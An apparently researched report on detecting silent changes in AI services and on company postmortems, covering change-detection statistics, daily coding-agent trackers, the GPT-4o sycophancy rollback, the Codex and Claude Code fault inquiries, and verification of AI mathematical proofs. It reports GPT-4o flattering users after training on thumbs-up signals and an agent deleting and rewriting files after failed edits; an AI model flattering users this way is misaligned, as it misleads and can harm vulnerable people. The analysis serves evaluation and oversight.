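Pairing helps less when the model is less consistent. If 20% of tasks change result, the tester needs about 1,700 tasks. If the two runs are no more alike than runs on different tasks, 42% change and pairing gives no advantage. The assumed 10% is plausible for multiple-choice questions. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that 12.2% of GPT-4's answers to a medical licensing exam changed between March and June, including some that went from one wrong answer to another. GPT-4's score on that exam fell by only about 4 points, because many of the changes cancelled out. For agents, 10% may be too low, since the web-building agents described earlier changed result on 11.5% of tasks between two identical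 runs.

All of these figures assume that each task counts as a pass or a fail, that results on different tasks are independent, and that the tester picks one comparison in advance. Ten questions about the same document aren't independent, so they provide less information than ten questions about ten documents. A tester with only 50 good tasks can run each one many times. This reduces the error due to chance as far as the budget allows, but the result applies only to those 50 tasks.

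### Detecting that something changed

A test of several thousand tasks is expensive, and few outsiders would repeat it every day. Daily-bench, a project that ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day, cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days. It is much cheaper to test only whether the model behind an API has changed since the previous day, not whether it is better or worse.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) do this by sending the single letter "x" as a prompt and asking for one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some APIs provide. A log probability is the natural logarithm of the pᵢ in the temperature formula, taken at T = 1. It gives much more information than the token itself. Suppose an update lowers a token's probability from 60% to 57%. Someone who sees only the output token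 would need more than 4,000 samples from before the update and as many from after it to detect the change reliably. The log probability moves from −0.51 to −0.56. If rounding on the chips makes each reading vary by about 0.05, hourly readings from the day before the update and the day after it are enough to show the shift clearly.

The test works as follows:

1. Collect N responses at one time and N at another, and average the log probability of each token within each group.
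2. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for every token, and average these differences into one number, S.
3. Mix all 2N responses together, split them at random into two new groups, and calculate S again. Repeat this many times.
4. Count how often a random split gives an S at least as large as the real one. If this almost never happens, the two groups probably came from different systems.

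Retraining or compressing a model usually alters all of its weights a little, so the change should show even on a meaningless prompt. To check this, Chauvin and his co-authors made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. Given one pair of samples from an altered model and one from an unaltered model, the test gave the altered pair the higher S 91.5% of the time. The figure for a benchmark of 100 algebra questions was 87.8%. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, running the algebra questions hourly would cost $332 a year, while sending the letter "x" hourly would cost 14 cents. The test could often detect a single step of fine-tuning, although it did less well with a common method of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the weights.

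The researchers then sent the letter every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular hosting company. They flagged 37 suspected changes. To avoid false alarms, they counted only jumps at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual variation, so they probably missed smaller changes. When they asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

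Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because most of the endpoints in the study served such models. But the rate per endpoint was also higher, at about 1.1 changes a year for open-weight models and 0.3 for closed ones, assuming that OpenAI, Azure and xAI served only closed models. The host of an open-weight model can change the software, the chips, the numerical precision or the system prompt, so the model may be less stable than a customer expects. The test flagged no changes in OpenAI's own 19 endpoints. The study included no endpoints run by Anthropic or Google, so it has no bearing on the complaints about Claude or Gemini.

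Many companies don't provide log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter did so. A second paper, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, gets by with the output tokens alone. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place, which the paper calls border inputs. If the raw scores of the two tokens differ by g, the model picks the leading one with probability

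1 / (1 + exp(−g / T))

When the logits of two candidate tokens differ by 0.05, the leading token comes out 51% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99% of the time at a temperature of 0.01. At low temperature, a tiny change to the weights that breaks a tie can therefore turn an even mix of two answers into the same answer almost every time.

To find border inputs, the researchers sent each endpoint one-token prompts, three times each at temperature zero, and kept those that produced more than one answer. They found at least one on 78% of 131 endpoints. For monitoring, they used five such prompts per endpoint where they could, collecting 50 answers to each as a reference and then three new answers a day. When two answers are equally likely, three samples will all match a quarter of the time, so one odd day is weak evidence of a change. The researchers therefore counted a change only if the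 new pattern lasted at least four days.

They found eight such changes in 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints. The changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, confirms one of them. On January 29 the company began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Monitoring an endpoint hourly would cost about 52 cents a year at the average prices of the endpoints tested, and about $2.20 at GPT-4.1's prices.

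Neither method can show that a change did harm. The Ministral model has twice as many parameters as the one it replaced and may well give better answers, though a customer who had carefully adjusted prompts to the old model could still be worse off. In the first study, one of the 37 suspected changes altered only the text attached to the probabilities, so it was probably a cosmetic change to the software that splits text into tokens. The tests will also flag a change when a company repairs a fault, and they detect differences far too small for any user to notice.

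The monitor can also miss real changes. A company could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, which might not affect the first token. Claude Code could get a worse system prompt while the API stayed the same. A company that wanted to avoid detection could recognise the monitor's prompt, the letter "x", and answer it from an old copy of the model, though Chauvin and his co-authors point out that getting caught would do more damage than an undisclosed update. So when the monitor detects no change, that is good evidence that the weights behind an endpoint are the same, but weaker evidence that the product is.

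The alarm is most useful for showing when something changed. A tester who knows that the change happened on a Tuesday can make a single planned comparison of task results from before and after that day. The earlier results must already exist, because the old version may no longer be available, so some outsiders run the same tasks every day, whether or not anyone is complaining.

### Daily trackers of coding agents

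MarginLab runs a public tracker that gives Claude Code 50 programming problems a day from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. It uses the same command-line program as customers, so it can detect faults in the harness as well as in the model. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the tracker counts a change as statistically significant if it exceeds ±13.8 points for a day's 50 cases, ±4.8 points for 350 cases and ±2.3 points for 1,400. It therefore needs about a month to detect a 3-point drop.

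Even these thresholds look slightly too low. The margin of ±13.8 points comes from the formula for one run of 50 tasks at about 55% accuracy, and it doesn't account for error in the baseline. A tracker that tests for a change every day at the 5% level will also raise false alarms. If the daily tests were independent and nothing ever changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month would be 79%.

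In late January 2026, MarginLab's tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4 points over the previous month, which several hundred people discussed in a Hacker News thread. Ofir Press, a co-author of the original SWE-bench, said that much of the change could come from running only 50 tasks once a day. He recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day and averaging the results. He added that overloaded servers at Anthropic could also affect the scores. Others replied that customers would want to know about that.

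Commenters also questioned the baseline. The chart began on January 8, although Anthropic had released the model, Opus 4.5, in November. If the model scored unusually well by chance when tracking began, its scores would later fall even if the model hadn't changed. A baseline of one week, or 350 cases, would by itself widen the margin for a month's change to about ±5 points, and a 4-point drop would fall within that margin. The drop may still have been partly real. An engineer on the Claude Code team said in the discussion that the company had introduced a fault in the harness on January 26 and removed it on January 28, but a two-day fault can explain only a small part of a month's decline.

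Trackers use small samples because larger ones are expensive. MarginLab's developers said their daily run would cost $100 to $150 at API prices, or $2 to $3 per task, so they used a subscription instead. At those prices, the schedule Press suggested would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day, though Anthropic could run it at cost.

LiveNerf, a volunteer project that began on September 24, 2026, gets more information out of each question. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes its first month. The developer started two and a half days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, to get a baseline before the usual complaints began. He first tried 2,336 questions from science and mathematics benchmarks, four times each. The model got about 97% of them either right every time or wrong every time, so those questions could hardly reveal a small change. He kept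 78 that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and ran them every day through a fixed version of Claude Code.

The model scored 58.4% over the first ten days, 59.2% over the next ten and 57.1% over the ten after that. The standard error of each change was 1.8 points, so neither change is distinguishable from chance. NinjaHawk calculated that the project could reliably detect a drop in a ten-day window only if it was at least about 6.6 points. But the 78 questions are only 3% of the original pool, so a 6.6-point drop on them alone would lower the score on the whole pool by about 0.2 points.

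NinjaHawk also made the model worse on purpose to check whether his test would detect it, which few testers in these disputes have done. Lowering the reasoning effort from high to medium reduced accuracy by 4.2 points (standard error 3.9), and lowering it to low reduced accuracy by 8.3 points (standard error 4.5), but neither result is conclusive. Replacing Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 5 lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, give or take 6.3, so that trial could not reliably distinguish the two models. The daily series has more data than these trials, but NinjaHawk has not shown that it would detect such a swap either. His month of steady scores is decent evidence against a large decline on hard exam questions, but it provides little evidence about long coding sessions, which are what most users of Claude Code complain about.

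Choosing borderline questions also brought in flawed ones. When NinjaHawk reviewed 80 questions, he found eight with apparently wrong answer keys and about 30 that were ambiguous. A model can look inconsistent on an ambiguous question because more than one answer is defensible. He kept all the questions in the panel and published the flaws he had found, since removing questions after seeing the results would have let him choose the outcome.

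Output length was a much clearer signal than accuracy. It fell by 26% at medium effort and by 62% at low effort, while the median in the daily series stayed between 588 and 606 tokens. If a company quietly reduced reasoning effort, the change would probably show up first in output length. But output also fell by 23% when Opus 5 replaced Opus 5.5, and a more efficient model would write less too, so a tester who sees shorter answers still has to check whether they are worse.

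## Companies investigating complaints about their own products

When a tracker's scores fall, outsiders have to guess the cause, but the company can look up what it changed that week, undo the change and see whether the problem goes away. OpenAI and Anthropic have published several accounts of such investigations since April 2025. The companies chose what to include and released almost none of the underlying data, so their accounts are more believable where they admit mistakes than where they rule out causes.

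### GPT-4o and flattery

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On April 24 and 25, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the default model, and users complained right away that the chatbot had started to flatter them absurdly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They describe a user who asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

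OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had passed. OpenAI tried the new version on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding and chat, and ran safety tests aimed mainly at direct harm by malicious users. In-house experts also spent time talking to the model. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of ordinary users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. Results on the question sets were generally good, and users in the A/B test liked the new version, but some of the experts said it "felt" slightly off. None of the checks measured sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI trusted the A/B test and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

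The A/B test was unlikely to catch this fault. OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked good on its own, together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. In the A/B test, OpenAI then judged the result by the same kind of clicks, along with side-by-side preferences and how much people used the chatbot. A model that has learned to please users will do well on such a test whether or not its answers are good.

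OpenAI and some of its employees disagree about how clear the warning was. According to the company's postmortem, its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, which the article says happened before the release. If they are right, OpenAI had identified the problem in time but had no measurement of it to weigh against the A/B test. Its rival Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

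OpenAI acted quickly after users complained. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published the full postmortem on Friday, May 2. The response was easier because all the changes had gone out in one update, anyone could see the fault in a single answer, and the old version was still available.

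The late-March version of ChatGPT that OpenAI restored was also somewhat sycophantic. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and since March he had been receiving strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back no further than March because it didn't want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. The five days from release to rollback are therefore only the time OpenAI took to restore the March version. A less flattering default model didn't come until August, with GPT-5. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though it did not tie them to particular versions. Comparing an update with the version before it can't reveal a fault that both share.

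### The Codex inquiry

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent and the main competitor of Claude Code. Complaints about it increased around September 15, 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5-Codex, a new model for the agent. OpenAI saw no sign of a fault in its own use of Codex or in its main statistics, but it announced an investigation on October 24 and made the plan public. Tibo (2025), who leads the Codex team, published the team's results a week later in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*.

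To get more useful complaints, the team first added a feedback command that let users mark a session as good, bad or faulty and describe it. Engineers could then trace the session to the exact machine that had produced it, and they were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. All OpenAI employees switched to the setup that customers use. The team also removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn a piece of code on for some users and off for others, and started removing 80 more. Sixty independent flags allow about a billion billion combinations, too many for any company to test. But if one of the removed flags was causing the trouble, the complaints may stop without anyone learning why.

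Meanwhile a separate group spent the week, from Monday to Friday, thinking up possible causes and checking them one by one.

| What the team examined | What it reported |
|---|---|
| Types of hardware | Slightly worse results on some older machines, which it took out of service |
| Compaction (summarising a long conversation to free up space) | Worse results after each compaction, and a growing share of sessions that used it |
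| Sampling, the step that picks each token | A bug that could make an answer switch language halfway, in less than 0.25% of sessions |
| File editing | After a failed edit, the model sometimes deleted the file and wrote it again, which is risky if something interrupts it |
| The API between Codex and the model | Two extra line breaks in each request, with no effect on quality |
| Versions of the program since 0.40, web search, two months of prompt changes | No regression |

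To investigate hardware, the team trained statistical models to predict how many users kept using Codex from hour to hour, based on details such as the program version, operating system, time of day and machine. It also ran its own tests on each type of hardware and found slight problems on some older machines, a finding the retention data partly supported. Retention alone would have been poor evidence, because people stop working for many reasons, but unlike benchmark results, it comes from real sessions.

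Tibo concluded that no single large fault explained a steady decline, and that the likely cause was a combination of small faults and changes in how people used Codex. The finding about compaction shows how changes in use could contribute. If a model does worse after each compaction and people start holding longer conversations, their average results get worse, so they can be right that Codex is serving them less well even though nobody has changed the model.

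Outsiders can't check much of this. The 0.25% is the only figure for how many users any fault affected. OpenAI rules out prompt changes as a cause, but the report contains no test scores or numbers of tasks, so readers can't tell whether the tests could have detected a 3-point drop or only a 20-point one. The report also doesn't date the faults, so readers can't check whether they match the rise in complaints. OpenAI also used the report for promotion, crediting Codex with making the investigation possible and ending with job openings.

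### The fault that OpenAI missed

The inquiry missed a fault that was active the whole time, according to *Ghost in the Codex Machine* by johnzfitch, the Codex user who traced it.

Programs that Codex runs on someone's computer need settings called environment variables to find the shared libraries they depend on. As a security measure, Codex deleted some of these variables when it started. Programs that relied on them often kept working, but without the fast mathematics library or the graphics chip, and without an error message. In johnzfitch's test, a calculation took 2.71 seconds with the variables missing and 0.239 seconds with them restored, a factor of about 11. The account also includes claims of 100- to 300-fold slowdowns for work on graphics chips, but no timings to support them.

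OpenAI's records confirm the main points. In *fix*, the note attached to the code change that removed the measure, OpenAI acknowledges that deleting the variables can cause "significant performance issues" and links to johnzfitch's report and an earlier one. OpenAI also says it added the measure as a precaution, not in response to a known security problem. The starting date, October 1, 2025, comes only from johnzfitch's account. johnzfitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI merged the fix the next day, after 100 days in which some users' programs had run many times slower than they should.

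OpenAI had compared Codex versions from 0.40 onwards, so the comparison included versions from before and after the change, which johnzfitch dates to 0.43. But it would have revealed the fault only on computers that find their libraries through those variables, and only if someone was timing the programs. OpenAI probably also missed the fault because, according to a comment in the deleted code, the measure was switched off in debug builds, which programmers use to look for faults. Asking all employees to use the public version was a good remedy for that, but it doesn't help if none of them has a computer set up like the affected customers'.

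The October report mentions that Codex retried some tasks with longer and longer time limits, and attributes this to the model's persistence. Programs running ten times too slowly would produce the same pattern. Nobody has published a check of whether any of those sessions came from affected computers.

This fault doesn't overturn OpenAI's conclusion, because the complaints began about two weeks before it did and it affected only people with particular setups. Neither OpenAI nor johnzfitch has counted those people. But the fault shows that some of OpenAI's best engineers could work full-time for a week and honestly report finding no large problem, even though some customers had a very large one.

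### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic began looking into complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026 and published its postmortem on April 23. It traced the complaints to three changes in the harness and reported that the API was unaffected.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Internal tests had shown that medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks, but the company misjudged how much users would mind the loss of intelligence. It displayed notices explaining how to switch back, but most people stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7 and called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

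The change of March 26 was meant to make old sessions cheaper to resume, and it contained a bug. It worked like this:

1. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier thinking in the conversation, so that at each turn the model can see why it made its previous edits.
2. Anthropic stores the processed conversation in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. It deletes the stored copy after a period of inactivity.
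3. When a user returned after more than an hour, the system had to process the whole conversation again. To shorten it, Claude Code was supposed to drop the old thinking once.
4. Because of the bug, it went on dropping all but the latest block of thinking at every turn for the rest of the session.

The model kept working but had less and less memory of the reasons for its actions. Users noticed repetition and odd choices of tools. Each deletion also made the cached copy useless, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits faster than expected. The company took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10. One commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* suspected that Anthropic really wanted to save itself money on idle sessions. The published evidence can't show which motive it had, because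 a shorter conversation saves money for both Anthropic and its users.

The bug had got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and daily use by Anthropic's staff. The company gives two reasons why its engineers couldn't reproduce it at first. An experiment with how messages queue was running only on internal accounts. A separate change in how Claude Code displays thinking suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic also calls sessions left idle for over an hour a "corner case", but Willison counted 11 of them open on his computer and estimated that he writes more prompts in such sessions than in new ones.

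When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16, it also added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, the company ran a wider set of tests, removing one line of the prompt at a time to measure each line's effect. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

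The 3% drop is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic has not published the number of tests, the number of tasks or the margin of error. A company that runs many tests should also expect an occasional drop by chance. Chance is less likely here because the drop appeared in two models, though their results on the same tasks are not fully independent. Removing the line was still sensible because doing so had almost no downside. InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's claim that the wording stayed in the prompt after April 20. Anthropic could settle that by publishing the prompt in use on each date.

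After the investigation, Anthropic gave its automated code reviewer the faulty change again. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is a single case, chosen because it had a known bug, and Anthropic has not said how often Opus 4.7 raises false alarms on correct code. Anthropic was also marketing Opus 4.7 as an improvement at the time.

### From first change to publication

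| Fault | First change | Fixed | Account published | Days to fix | Days to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | Apr 24, 2025 | Apr 29 | May 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 quality bug | Aug 5, 2025 | Sep 4 | Sep 17 | 30 | 43 |
| Codex library settings | Oct 1, 2025 | Jan 9, 2026 | Jan 8 (by a user) | 100 | 99 |
| Claude Code effort setting | Mar 4, 2026 | Apr 7 | Apr 23 | 34 | 50 |
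| Claude Code lost thinking | Mar 26, 2026 | Apr 10 | Apr 23 | 15 | 28 |
| Claude Code length limits | Apr 16, 2026 | Apr 20 | Apr 23 | 4 | 7 |

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page on its public status site, records the earlier bug in Claude Sonnet 4. The bug affected a small percentage of requests from August 5, 2025, and more of them from August 29. A separate bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. Unlike the faults of 2026, both bugs also affected people who called the models through the API.

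How quickly a company responds seems to depend more on how many users a fault affects than on how severe it is. GPT-4o's flattery reached all users within two days, and OpenAI acted within three. The Codex fault made some programs eleven times slower, but only on certain computers, and it lasted 100 days.

Faults that show up in usage counts are also quicker to find. On June 25, 2026, Codex users noticed that a single message could use up their entire allowance. Codex Resets, a site that logs announcements about usage limits, keeps an early post in which Tibo wrote that OpenAI's investigation had not shown that users were widely affected. According to 虎嗅网's *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026), a Chinese report, OpenAI announced on June 30 that it had found several overlapping faults, including automatic code reviews that ran too often and background tasks that kept retrying. OpenAI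 could compare the complaints with its own counts because it records every token its customers use, whereas no such record exists for the quality of an answer.

### Why the companies' own tests missed the faults

Most of these faults were in the harness, so a company that tested the model by sending it questions through the API would have seen nothing wrong with Claude Code in the spring of 2026.

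Testing the whole product isn't enough either if every test runs a fresh session without a break. Claude Code lost its thinking only after an hour's pause, so an agent that works through a benchmark problem without stopping, as in MarginLab's tracker, never triggers the bug. To catch it, a tester would have had to start a task, wait more than an hour, continue, and compare the result with that of an uninterrupted session.

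Averages hide faults that affect only some sessions:

drop in the average = share of sessions affected × drop within those sessions

A fault that lowers the success rate by 20 points in 10% of sessions lowers the overall rate by only 2 points. If the success rate is normally about 70%, a test on a random mix of sessions would need around 8,200 tasks per run to detect that drop reliably. A test on affected sessions alone would need fewer than 100. Finding those sessions is the hard part, and complaints can identify them if they record the version, the settings and what the user did beforehand. OpenAI's new feedback command collected such details for Codex.

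Several faults at once are even harder to recognise, because people describe different symptoms that come and go. In late March, a Claude Code user might have had the lower effort setting, the lost thinking, both or neither. Anthropic says the combined effect "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation" and that the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. An investigator who looks for a single cause of every complaint will reject each real cause, because none explains all the reports.

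The dates also provide a way to check Anthropic's explanation. Between April 10 and April 16, none of the three faults was active for people who had updated the program, while BridgeMind's claim that Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed" was spreading. If the three faults caused most of the complaints, new reports of bad sessions should have fallen that week and risen again after April 16. Publicity would blur the pattern, because people also complain about problems they have read about. Anthropic has the dated feedback, but its postmortem doesn't include a chart of daily reports by program version, which would have been better evidence than the explanation alone.

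Both companies responded by changing how they test. Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version, to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever the system prompt changes, and to gradually introduce any changes that might reduce intelligence. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the numbers look good. That last commitment goes furthest, because it lets the doubts of a few experienced testers outweigh a favourable measurement. Its drawback is that testers will sometimes dislike a real improvement.

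### Early denials

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, writes that Anthropic's public messages before the postmortem implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Later the company said it had made some of the changes for users' benefit. When it finally confirmed three faults, many users were angrier about the earlier messages than about the faults, and several complained that it had "gaslit" them. Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open and told Fortune that it had documented the problems "in full".

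Some of Anthropic's denials were probably true but didn't address users' main complaint. In September 2025 and again in April 2026, the company said that it never intentionally degrades its models. Users were mostly asking whether the product had got worse, and both times it had. Anthropic had also deliberately chosen a lower effort setting for Claude Code, knowing from its own tests that this made the product slightly less intelligent. The denial is true only if "model" excludes the product's settings, a distinction that few customers make.

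Nobody has measured how much the denials harmed Anthropic. Some customers said they had cancelled, but there is no published count, and the company's annualised revenue had more than tripled since the end of 2025, to $30 billion. The damage to its credibility is clearer, because the postmortem did little to change many users' belief that it was secretly rationing computing power. After a company issues a mistaken denial, customers are likely to doubt its next one, even if it is correct.

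Anthropic had no measurements of its own to offer, and some of the figures that circulated from other people were weak. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code by tracking defects, security issues and task completion, but Nolan does not report how many tasks the figure is based on. The article also cites Veracode, which sells code-security products and found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of test tasks, compared with 51% and 50% for two older Claude models. These nearly equal rates are no evidence that Claude declined. OpenAI's models did much better, at around 30%, which is some evidence of a difference between the companies.

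OpenAI was more careful in its messages about Codex. It announced the October 2025 inquiry while its own statistics still looked normal, so it didn't have to retract anything later. On May 15, 2026, when users reported that GPT-5.5 was doing worse in Codex, Tibo posted that the team was investigating and had nothing conclusive yet. Altman (2026) added that the answer is sometimes "i got used to the current level of magic". That is a reasonable possibility to raise, since Chen and colleagues found that voters' standards rise, but it will annoy users who have a real fault. Tibo also wrote that "systems are healthy", which is weak reassurance because OpenAI's statistics had shown no problem in October either.

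Outside engineers interviewed in LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) wanted earlier notice more than longer explanations. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, said that during an incident developers most value a sign that someone is investigating, even if the cause is still unknown. With such notice, they can save their logs, hold off on changing their own code and send in examples while the fault persists. Anthropic gave this kind of notice in September 2025, when it acknowledged the degraded answers on its status page and listed the affected models and dates eight days before publishing the technical postmortem.

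## Independent checks of announced results and scores

Companies also announce successes, and outsiders can check some of these much more easily than complaints about quality. Mathematical proofs are the easiest to check, because a mathematician can read a proof without access to the model that wrote it, and whether the proof is correct doesn't depend on who profits from it.

### Erdős problems that were already solved

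The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", as quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

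Bloom replied that Weil's post was "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. The Decoder explains that "open" on Bloom's site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Finding forgotten papers is useful, but Weil had announced a different ability. He deleted the post.

Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two hobbyists in their early twenties, made the same mistake when they announced an AI solution to Problem 333 on Christmas morning, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in a 1977 paper. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 of the problems marked open. Its system had solved four and found old solutions to nine more. Anyone who relied on Bloom's "open" label alone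 to announce those 13 answers as discoveries would have been wrong about nine of them.

Real solutions followed within weeks. On January 4, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Terence Tao also credited GPT-5.2 Pro with solving an Erdős problem "more or less autonomously". Tao added that many of these problems had received little attention, so their age is a poor guide to their difficulty.

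That caveat didn't apply to the unit distance problem, a famous conjecture from 1946 that an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. OpenAI published the counterexample with a paper in which nine mathematicians commented on whether it was correct and why it mattered. One of them, Jacob Tsimerman, announced in July that he was leaving academia for a job at OpenAI. This would be a reason to doubt a benchmark score the nine had vouched for, but it matters much less for a published proof, which other mathematicians improved on within weeks.

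### What a proof checker settles

Bloom complains that people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI wrote and checked and that no human has read. OpenAI created a similar problem on a larger scale on October 6, 2026, when it published 372 mathematical results from an internal model. Experts would need months to read that many papers. For many of the results, OpenAI therefore supplied a version for Lean, a proof checker. Lean works roughly like this:

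1. An author, who may be an AI, writes the definitions and the theorem in Lean's formal language.
2. The author writes the proof in the same language, in enough detail for Lean to reduce it to small steps, each of which follows by a fixed rule from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results.
3. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step and rejects the proof if a single one fails.

A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to follow the argument or trust its author. But the reader still has to check the definitions and the theorem statement, because Lean checks the theorem as written, which may differ from the one the author meant. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and the ordinary rule (a − b) + b = a fails for a = 2 and b = 3. An AI could "disprove" a carelessly translated conjecture with such a counterexample, which would have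 no bearing on the original problem.

Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the status of the results in *On mass-produced math*. They counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the 372 results, or about 156, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three results and repaired 14 others, which Leech and his co-authors consider normal for research mathematics. The withdrawals amount to less than 1% of the results, though that counts only errors found in the first four days.

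Checking went even faster later that month. On October 18, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how strongly waves can focus. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI had a Lean version the next day and then asked outside experts how to release it. OpenAI published the proof and the Lean version on October 26. Until recently, turning a proof into Lean code was slow work for specialists. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on mathematics and AI, reported in November that AI's ability to do this is changing the field.

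OpenAI also disproved the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems, and checked that proof in Lean too. It still asked three specialists to lead the work of verifying and explaining the result. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, had helped propose the hypothesis, so they are well placed to judge whether the formal statement expresses it correctly.

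Experts were even more necessary for checking the result on Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. OpenAI released a proof that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of a Millennium Prize problem. Before anyone can check such a proof, people have to agree on what "well defined" means for a quantum theory. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, within weeks of its release. But Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) criticised OpenAI in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* for not properly crediting the earlier human work that the proof builds on.

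Lean can't show whether a proof is new or who deserves credit for it, because it checks only whether the proof is valid. If the ten solutions that GPT-5 found in October 2025 were correct, they would all have passed once translated into Lean. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) describes a similar dispute over OpenAI's agents, which took 88 hours to solve a problem that people had worked on for years. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises better citations in future releases and mentions advice from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

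A correct proof also doesn't show how much help the model had. OpenAI published its prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 results. It claims that the results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each. Even after outsiders confirm that a theorem is true, they can't confirm how the model proved it without access to the model.

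They also can't check how often the model fails. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so 372 results is a rate of 9%. OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems. An earlier OpenAI announcement reported a rate of 45%. The problems were probably different, so the lower rate doesn't show that the model got worse. The difference is a reason to set the list of problems before the model tries them, as a benchmark does. Epoch AI has made a benchmark out of Erdős problems to bring some rigour to these claims.

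### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

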